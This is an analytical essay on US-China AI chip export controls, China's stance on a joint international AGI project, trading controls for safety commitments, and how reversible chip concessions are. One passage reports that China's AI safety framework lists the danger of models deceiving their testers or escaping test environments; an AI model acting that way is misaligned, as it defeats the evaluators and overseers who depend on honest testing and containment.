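China's official plans for international AI cooperation concern rules and access rather than building AGI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports an international institution under the United Nations and opposes using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, an evident reference to the American controls. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for helping developing countries build data centres and for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", a phrase quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI favours an international halt, so it picked out the statements that suggest China might cooperate.

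At the same conference in 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and rules in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It is independent of the United Nations, although China insists on the UN as the main channel. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI safe and fair, which does not commit its members to training a model together.

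The organisation has its headquarters in China and presents itself as serving developing countries. A joint project founded by the United States and eight allies would give Beijing neither advantage. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That position would be hard to reconcile with a project in which only the founders could switch off the computers.

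It is also uncertain how much Beijing wants AGI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept. He describes a strategy of spreading AI through industry and government instead of putting all of China's resources into the most advanced models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that this is a free choice. He told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power. Both could be right, because a government that can't lead in the most advanced models has good reason to say it has other priorities.

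### Why Beijing restricts chips that its companies want

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip has about 15 percent of the H200's total processing performance, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence. In July Washington told Nvidia it would grant licences, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC because of strong Chinese demand.

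Then, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way to control the chip. The regulator cited American proposals to make chips report their location, and claimed that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

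National pride may have contributed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting. Beijing also had a lasting economic reason, because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is a sale that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker loses. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

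Beijing has been less consistent about the H200, which is much better than anything Chinese companies can make in large numbers. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that customs officials had been told not to let the chip in. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Officials had also considered making each buyer take a certain proportion of Chinese chips. Beijing seems to be trying to get enough American chips for its leading AI companies while keeping a market for Huawei.

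The number of H200s Nvidia delivered is uncertain. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter would pay for about 90,000 chips at the $27,000 each that Reuters had reported. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another quarter.

It is easier to establish what the companies want. Applications to BIS covered 3.4 million chips, and even if some applications were duplicates or fraudulent, Chinese companies clearly wanted far more American chips than their government would let them import.

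### How many chips China can make

Beijing can refuse some American chips without running short only if Chinese factories can replace them. Chan (2026) testified to a congressional committee in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. These are company plans reported in the press, not counts of finished chips. Earlier estimates varied widely. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, while SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese factories could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000.

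Huawei advertises the 950PR as performing 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H200. The estimates for 2026 can therefore be compared as follows:

| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | Equivalent in H200s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Bloomberg: Huawei's plan for the 910C | 600,000 | 480,000 |
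| Chan: Huawei's plan for the 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Chan: Cambricon's plan, all models | 500,000 | Depends on the mix |

Even Huawei's full output of the 950PR would provide less than half the computing power of the nearly 880,000 American chips that BIS had approved by May. This comparison makes the 950PR look better than it is because it uses TPP, which doesn't measure memory. Huawei gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds or thousands of them into one system, which uses more electricity than an American system of similar computing power.

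Estimates of the Chinese market also differ. Chan cites the research firm IDC, which found that Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. TrendForce, another research firm, puts foreign suppliers at 34 percent of the AI server market that year, which would leave Chinese suppliers with about two-thirds. TrendForce expects the Chinese share to reach nearly 80 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times. The two firms measure somewhat different markets, but both see China moving away from Nvidia. Chinese suppliers' share would also rise if imports stopped, so a growing share doesn't mean that China has enough chips.

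Analysts disagree about what limits China's AI chip production. Chan thinks it is the capacity to make advanced processors. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories print the finest patterns in several steps with older machines. Each extra step adds cost and chances for error. Press reports in 2025 put the share of usable chips at about 40 percent for Huawei's 910C and 20 percent for Cambricon's best models. SemiAnalysis thought high-bandwidth memory was the tighter limit, because Huawei was using up memory stockpiled before the United States restricted its export in December 2024.

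The number of silicon wafers the factories process could help settle whether processors or memory would limit China's AI chip production. Chan writes that Chinese foundries want to increase advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A wafer holds about 80 processors of the size used in the 910C, so if 20 to 40 percent are usable, 20,000 wafers would yield 320,000 to 640,000 processors. That would be too few for Huawei's and Cambricon's plans, and processors would be the bottleneck. But the industry usually quotes capacity per month. If these figures are monthly, the factories could make several million processors a year, and memory would probably run out first.

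Better tools would ease either shortage, and China seems to value help with production at least as much as finished chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips, while H200s would compete with them. A joint project that offered China only the right to buy Nvidia's chips might therefore offer the kind of relief Beijing values less.

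### Whether Beijing would join without receiving chips

Suppose a joint project offered China a tenth of the votes and remote use of computers in the Netherlands and Texas. China would receive no chips, and only other governments could shut the computers down. Nobody has made Beijing such an offer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the September summit that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. Whether Beijing would accept therefore has to be inferred from how it has acted in similar situations.

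Access to computing power is the best reason to expect China to join a joint project. ByteDance's and Alibaba's plans for data centres in Southeast Asia show that Chinese companies are willing to depend on chips abroad. Under the remote access rule, a licensed project might become one of the few legal ways for Chinese researchers to use large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips. It also would not take sales from Huawei inside China.

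Membership would also give Beijing a say in the project. If it thought the Americans were about to build AGI, even a tenth of the votes and advance notice of each training run would be better than finding out afterwards. Safety could be another reason to join. China's latest AI safety framework lists the danger that models might improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or escape from test environments, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated such dangers as almost theoretical, so official opinion may have changed since then. But the framework is only guidance, and Beijing could act on it at home without joining the project.

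The main reason to expect China to refuse to join the project is that it would depend on computing power that others could cut off. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 partly because it suspected that Americans could switch the chips off remotely. The joint project would openly include that capability. China could lose its computing power in any serious dispute, perhaps over Taiwan, after its own programme had fallen behind because its best researchers were working abroad.

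Beijing might also object to its junior status. It accepted a foreign host for ITER, which is in France, but there it is a full member with access to all the results. In 2003 China agreed to contribute €200 million to Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, but the Europeans excluded it from the secure government service and from important decisions. China went on to build BeiDou, its own global system, which now competes with Galileo.

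Beijing might also object to the exposure if membership brought inspectors into Chinese data centres. Zhao points out that Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives independent evaluators continuing access to its laboratory. If the project required such access for foreigners, Beijing would have to allow them more than it allows independent Chinese experts.

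Beijing would probably refuse to join if it had to give up its national programme. It might well accept if membership required few concessions and let it keep developing chips and models at home, as it did with satellites. Such a deal would be much less useful to the other members, because the race they hoped to end would continue.

The founders could make the project more acceptable to China by giving it its own kill switch. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations called for "ensuring that mankind has the ability to press the stop button". A switch would let China stop the computers without letting it use or copy the model, so it would add little risk of theft. However, China could use the switch to halt the project whenever its own programme needed time to catch up.

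## Whether to trade the controls for Chinese commitments

The other members of a joint project would want China to make promises, for example to let inspectors into its data centres or to keep the weights of dangerous models off the internet. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return. Policy analysts debated this kind of trade throughout 2026. Most were considering an AI safety agreement rather than a shared AGI programme, but negotiators would face the same choice if China wanted to join a shared programme.

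### The case for a trade, and the alternatives

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls when they were new, but shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026 he told The Wire China that Washington should be willing to bargain over them. He worries about criminals and terrorists getting powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't recall. Since many of the best ones are Chinese, American restrictions alone would achieve little. If Washington and Beijing both agreed to review models before release and keep dangerous ones closed, Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for such a deal.

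Mallaby thinks the United States would give up little by trading away the controls, because China is only about six months behind despite them. He also points out that the United States made nuclear agreements with Soviet leaders it didn't trust. His evidence that Beijing might be interested is weaker. It comes from about 30 conversations on an eight-day trip, in which Chinese researchers and executives brought up AI safety without being asked. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

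Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replied to him in the CFR podcast debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, so he doubts they would negotiate in good faith. He also sees no need to offer them concessions. No government wants terrorists to have an AI that can design biological weapons, so China already has a reason to restrict one. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while competing in most other ways. However, the shared interest may not be enough. Mallaby suggests that China could restrict a dangerous model at home and still let its developers release it abroad, where it would mainly threaten Western computer networks.

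McGuire would tighten the controls. He thinks a bigger lead would let the United States decide which AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them. In a May 2026 policy memo summarised by Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release their products faster and test them less. It said both governments would also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls. Bessent told CNBC during the May summit that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was, but he did not say how much of the lead came from the controls.

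A lead can't be enough to produce an agreement, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved nothing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues that tighter controls make agreement less likely. He complains that Anthropic's memo never explains how cooperation on safety would survive the anger that further restrictions would cause. In 2025 he had argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that no safety rules can work worldwide without China, and that the controls keep China from helping to write them. He also fears that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it expected the rival to reach AGI first, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made.

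Events in 2026 only partly support Triolo. Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue although it still couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, and Xi received Trump warmly three days after Washington restricted remote access. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks safety talks have become less likely. But she blames the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, which exposed a fight inside the Trump administration and left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. Triolo's argument is stronger for a joint project than for a dialogue, because two hostile governments can exchange testing methods but would find it much harder to share staff and computers.

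Other analysts would keep the controls out of safety talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He thinks China now has its own reasons to discuss extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for them, and one of Anthropic's founders said the results resembled his company's. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the talks should not be a negotiation at all. Experts would compare methods, and neither side would adopt safeguards in exchange for concessions. They cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his policy depend on the other's. McGuire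 also wants to keep the controls off the agenda, though he would tighten them, while MacCarthy and Schonander's paper takes no position on tightening them.

This approach can produce only commitments that each government would be willing to make anyway. It might be enough for sharing tests, but it gives China no new reason to accept the foreign inspectors or the limit on its training runs that a joint project would probably need. Beijing may also refuse to treat the subjects separately. Its commerce ministry said the remote access rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi, according to Global Times.

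Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a different reason not to build a strategy on the controls. The British think tank expects the controls to lose value because smugglers evade them, developers find ways to do more with fewer chips, and countries can benefit a great deal from smaller models. It recommends adding limits on training and checks on who uses advanced models, so that a rival would have to get around several barriers at once. McGuire expects the controls to gain value instead, because he thinks the computing power needed for the best models will grow faster than China's supply. If Chatham House is right, the United States will get less for the controls each year it waits to trade them, whereas McGuire's forecast implies that waiting will improve its bargaining position.

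In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued for relaxing the controls without asking China for anything in return. It argued that AI progress had reached a plateau and that the controls mainly cost American companies sales. The plateau claim looked doubtful by April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly.

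### What the trades of 2025 and 2026 bought

The US government was already trading some of the controls for minerals and money while analysts debated whether to trade them for safety. Rhodium Group's July 2025 analysis, *Back to the Future*, distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking tools, from "transactional" ones that Washington uses for bargaining.

The United States used its restrictions on chip-design software for bargaining. BIS imposed them by letter in late May 2025 and had lifted them by 3 July, after Trump telephoned Xi and the two sides met in London. Some Chinese customers had regained access in early June. *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (The Strategist, 2025) connects the reversal with American efforts to get more rare earths and magnets, which Chinese export licensing was holding up. The restrictions were only a few weeks old, but The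 Strategist warned that giving them up would encourage Beijing to ask for more. By August, Chinese officials were reportedly asking for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory.

It is less clear whether the H20 licences that Washington promised in July 2025 were part of a trade. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested they were a concession in return for magnets, but Bessent had told the Senate a month earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". If the licences were a concession, Beijing soon showed that it placed little value on them by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

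The clearest exchange was the trade truce of November 2025, in which BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule on companies owned by organisations on its export control lists, and China suspended its latest controls on rare earths. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Despite the suspension, exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

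For allowing H200 sales, the United States got a 25 percent payment on the chips but no known promise from Beijing.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up the AI incident channel, hold another round of the AI dialogue and discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, as The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* reports. Washington refused to negotiate over its chip controls.

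| Trade | What the US gave | What the US received | Chinese AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software, mid-2025 | Lifted restrictions a few weeks old | Steps towards better supply of rare earths | None known |
| H20, July 2025 | Promised licences | Possibly magnets; officials contradicted each other | None known |
| Truce, November 2025 | Suspended the rule on listed companies' subsidiaries | Suspension of new rare-earth controls and of the minerals ban | None known |
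| H200, December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case review | 25 percent payment | None known |
| Truce extension, September 2026 | Two more months of the truce, but no chip relief | Coal purchases and continued mineral supply | Incident channel and more talks, but no limits on AI |

The only deal that included anything on AI was the one in which the United States refused to discuss chips. This slightly favours keeping AI commitments and chips separate, but a hotline and a meeting are much easier to agree on than a limit on training. The earlier trades don't show that China would refuse to exchange AI commitments for chips, because the United States isn't known to have asked for such an exchange.

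They do show that China has another way to get relief. If withholding minerals can get controls lifted, Beijing has less reason to offer concessions on AI. Washington also weakens its position when it promises relief without asking for anything in return. CNA reports that Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Rhodium Group noticed a similar problem with relaxing the controls whenever Huawei catches up, because this rewards China for improving its own chips. It gives China no reason to make its AI safer.

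China has a mixed record of keeping these deals. American officials complained before the Shenzhen summit that it had not bought all the farm goods it had promised, and Bessent described the two-month extension as a "compliance period". But China extended its suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November, eight days after Washington announced the remote access rule. Customs records can show whether China has bought soya beans or shipped gallium. It would be much harder to tell whether China was secretly training a large model, so its conduct in trade is only weak evidence of how it would behave in an AI agreement.

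### How much the controls slow China

How much the United States would lose by relaxing the controls depends on how well they work. Mallaby's estimate of a six-month gap is only an impression, and McGuire said in their debate that the gap was hard to determine. The research group Epoch AI compared models on many public tests and found that Chinese models were on average about seven months behind American ones between 2023 and 2025. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the best American models solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than DeepSeek's best. The centre tested the models directly, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls.

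None of these figures measures how far behind China would be without the controls. Chinese developers might have been several months behind anyway, because they had less money or started later. They can also narrow the gap by training on American models' answers. If American companies released fewer models or blocked this copying, the gap could grow without any change in the chip rules.

Estimates of computing power are a better measure of the controls' effect. McGuire calculates that even on generous assumptions Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He adds that Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and that Huawei's own plans imply a 17-fold difference in two years. McGuire helped design the policy, but Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power, and their applications for 3.4 million American chips suggest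 that they are.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that American chips would still provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Nearly half of that would come from chips rented abroad, so the remote access rule could affect almost a third of China's total. Either side of the debate could cite the estimate, since it suggests that the controls have left China with a lot of American computing power and that stricter controls could do considerable damage.

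Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases are firmer evidence but cover only what investigators have caught. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 6,000 chips at $27,000 each. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design companies, Sophgo and PowerAir. This helps explain why estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 AI chips to 700,000 or more.

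Successful Chinese models don't prove that China can do without American chips. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that China could legally buy until October 2023. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek could also have lawfully trained its next model on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Brookings writes that Zhipu's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips. That would be better evidence of independence, but nobody outside Zhipu is known to have verified it.

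The controls have therefore almost certainly reduced the number of chips Chinese developers can use and made those chips more expensive to obtain. Chinese models have still come within a year of the best American ones. Nobody has reliably measured how many months of the American lead come from the controls, and the case for a trade depends heavily on that number.

### When relief is worth its cost

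A simple inequality helps to show where the two sides disagree. Relief is worth giving if

p × V > C

Here p is the probability that China keeps its commitment, V is the value of the commitment to the United States, and C is the loss to the United States from the relief. One can measure V and C in months of American lead. If the United States would give up ten months of its lead to be certain that China kept the commitment, V is 10. If the relief would shorten that lead by two months, C is 2.

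V should include only what China wouldn't do without the relief. Mallaby himself expects Beijing to restrict its most dangerous models at home for its own security. If so, the United States would be granting the relief mainly to stop Chinese companies from releasing those models abroad, and V would be smaller than the value of the whole agreement.

Suppose an optimist who broadly agrees with Mallaby thinks China has a 50 percent chance of complying, values the commitment at 10 and puts the loss from easing the controls at 2. A sceptic closer to McGuire thinks the chance is 30 percent, values the commitment at 8 and puts the loss at 6, because the controls will matter more as models need more computing power. These numbers are invented, and neither man has endorsed them.

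| Assumptions | p | V | C | p × V | Worth giving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Sceptic | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 2.4 | No |
| Optimist with the sceptic's probability | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Optimist with the sceptic's value | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Optimist with the sceptic's cost | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Sceptic with the optimist's cost | 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 2.4 | Yes |

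With these numbers, the answer depends on the estimated loss from easing the controls. The optimist would still favour the trade after accepting the sceptic's view of China's honesty, and the sceptic would favour it after accepting the optimist's view of the controls. Trust matters more when the estimated loss is larger. The optimist, who puts the loss at 2, needs only a 20 percent chance of compliance to break even, while the sceptic, who puts it at 6, needs 75 percent.

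How much the United States would give up also depends on the kind of relief it offers. It would probably give up less by allowing remote use of chips in the Netherlands than by allowing Blackwell chips in Shanghai, because the other members could switch off the chips in the Netherlands. It would give up the most by allowing exports of chipmaking tools, but help with chip production may be the relief most likely to persuade Beijing.

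The calculation is limited because a month of lead may be worth far more just before AGI than it is now, and because China might keep part of its promise. The optimist and the sceptic would also have to agree on what the commitment was before they could compare their estimates of its value.

### Relief on joining or after good conduct

The inequality assumes that the United States provides the chips before it finds out whether China complies, as it would under Forethought's draft treaty. The project could instead require China to follow the rules under inspection for, say, two years before receiving the chips.

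If inspectors never made mistakes, the United States would then ease the controls only when China had complied. The expected gain would be p × (V − C) instead of p × V − C. With the sceptic's numbers, easing the controls when China joins loses 3.6 months, while easing them after good conduct gains 0.3 × (8 − 6) = 0.6 months.

But the gain is small, and a few mistakes by the inspectors would wipe it out. The sceptic thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will cheat. If inspectors had a one-in-seven chance of missing the cheating, the expected loss would be about 0.7 × 1/7 × 6 = 0.6 months, and the trade would only break even. The project would therefore do better to attach rewards to promises it can check. Anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, although the release can't be undone. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but they may never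 find a hidden data centre.

China would also have to trust the United States, which has often changed its chip rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which Guo thinks has reduced Trump's ability to deliver on his promises. China could reasonably suspect that a different Congress or president would refuse to supply the chips after two years of China's good conduct, so it would probably demand something on the day it joined.

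Remote access could serve as that first reward, because the other members would keep the chips. The later reward would have to be better than the H200, which China can already buy under licence without promising anything about AI. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying after the Shenzhen summit that China had ordered few H200s, so even a guaranteed supply might not be enough. If Washington keeps relaxing its rules as Chinese chips improve, the project will have to offer newer and newer chips to give China a reason to keep its commitments.

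## Withdrawing relief if China defects

If China broke its commitments, the other members could end its remote access to a Dutch data centre within minutes, but they couldn't take back what Chinese engineers had learned about running a chip factory. Their loss would therefore depend on which concessions they had made first and how long the breach went unnoticed.

### Which concessions are reversible

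The table runs from the easiest concession to withdraw to the hardest.

| Rank | Concession | Effect of withdrawing it | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access | All use stops within minutes | Results already downloaded |
| 2 | Licences for future sales | New shipments stop within days | Every chip already delivered |
| 3 | Spare parts and servicing | Equipment gradually fails | Parts in stock and whatever still works |
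| 4 | Delivered chips | None, unless the chips contain a working lock | The chips, for years |
| 5 | Chipmaking tools | None at first; output may fall if servicing also stops | The tools and the chips they go on making |
| 6 | Knowledge | None | All of it |

Remote access is the easiest relief to withdraw because China doesn't control the chips, the power supply or the user accounts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to control AI hardware and judges that cloud companies can already close a customer's account. A Chinese user who expected to lose access could still download as much as possible beforehand.

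Licences for future sales are nearly as easy to withdraw. The EAR let BIS suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and sellers react quickly. TSMC, for example, reportedly paused some deliveries after BIS tightened its foundry rule in November 2026. But buyers can also act before controls tighten. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a Hong Kong importer that traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, probably because it expected the tighter controls that came in April.

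Withdrawing spare parts and servicing works more slowly, but it affects equipment already in China. In October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC within days of the new US rules, but YMTC kept producing chips. The threat also weakens as China learns to make its own tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that in 2025 Chinese toolmakers gained market share in machines that deposit, etch and clean layers of material. They remained weak in lithography, which prints the circuit patterns, so losing service on lithography machines would probably hurt China longest.

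Delivered chips rank lower because they work without the seller's help. Chipmaking tools rank lower still, since a factory can keep using them to make new chips after the agreement has collapsed. They rank above knowledge only because most need outside maintenance. The ranking measures how easily relief can be withdrawn, not how dangerous it is. For example, nobody could take back a method for testing whether a model is safe, but the United States might be glad for China to keep it.

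### How many chips China would keep

If shipments arrive at a steady rate, the number of chips China retains is

chips retained = monthly shipments × (months before the breach + months to detect it and act)

With 50,000 chips a month, a breach after 12 months and a delay of four months, China keeps

50,000 × (12 + 4) = 800,000

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China, so another 800,000 would increase that stock by about 70 percent. If those 800,000 chips were H200s and China could connect them for a single training run, they could reach 10²⁷ operations, the figure in Forethought's draft treaty, in a little over five weeks.

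Only 200,000 of the 800,000 chips arrive after the breach. Cutting the delay from four months to one would reduce the total to 650,000, but if China waited two years before cheating, it would keep 1.4 million with the four-month delay. The other members can improve their inspections but can't control when China cheats, so a limit on the total number of chips in China would protect them better than fast detection alone.

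Four months may also be optimistic. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates smuggling, published findings in 2026 on chip shipments dating back to 2022. Models can also provide evidence. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that Will Depue, an American researcher, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of six models from four Chinese companies. Training starts from random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the chip that generates them. Depue's method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it works only after a company publishes its weights, and it can't show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre the company lawfully rented abroad. If detection and action took two years, China would keep 1.8 million chips.

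#### Ageing

Chips lose value because they break and because better ones appear. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. The table applies that rate to the 800,000 chips and assumes that none are replaced. The last column also assumes that the best new chips double in speed every two years, which is close to the improvement from the H100 to the B200.

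| Years after deliveries stop | Chips still working | Equivalent in chips that had kept up with the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 728,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 662,000 | 331,000 |
| 4 | 549,000 | 137,000 |

After four years, the chips would be about a sixth as useful in a race to build the best model. But that decline would offer little protection against a particular dangerous ability, because Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for such abilities may fall over time. If it halved every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models, the 662,000 chips left after two years could do what 5.3 million could do when deliveries stopped.

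#### The comparison with remote access

If China had used the same 800,000 chips in the Netherlands, it would lose access to all of them at the cut-off. With the chips in China, it would have up to 9.6 million chip-months of computing in the following year, minus any lost when chips break.

Cutting off remote access doesn't undo what China has already done with the chips. During the four-month delay, the growing stock of chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for three training runs at Forethought's limit. But the host of a data centre should notice misuse sooner because it can see which jobs are running. If it stopped an illicit job after one week, the chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a twentieth as many. This advantage disappears if China commits the breach elsewhere, such as in a hidden data centre in China.

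### What the Iran deal teaches

The best-known attempt to make relief reversible is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted inspections, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto.

They did this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to restore sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council did not then adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force. Russia could veto a resolution to continue the relief, but that would only bring back the sanctions.

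France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's enrichment far beyond the agreed limits. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China still deny that the Europeans' snapback was valid. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, and that the Council's resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans reply that they had started the procedure in January 2020. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant.

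A joint project could copy the reversed vote, so that relief for China would end unless members voted to continue it. China and its friends could not then keep the relief by blocking a decision. The project should also decide in advance whether a member that has broken its own promises can accuse another member of breaking theirs, since that question caused much of the dispute over Iran.

Several features of the Iran deal's snapback would work badly for chips. China would receive another 50,000 chips during a 30-day wait in the earlier example, so deliveries would have to stop when a member made the accusation. The Iran deal also protected some contracts signed before the sanctions returned. With a similar exemption, China could order several years' supply in advance. Sanctions mostly stop future trade, so snapback belongs in the second rank of the table. Iran kept what it had learned about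 advanced centrifuges, and China would similarly keep the chips and knowledge it had already received.

Washington also needs such a procedure less, because BIS can revoke its own licences without anyone else's approval. It would be more useful for committing the project's other governments to act together and for reassuring China that relief would end only after an agreed process.

### Controlling chips after delivery

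The calculation would change if the seller could find or disable chips after delivery. Location checks, expiring licences and remote disabling could help, but only location checks are close to ready.

#### Location checks

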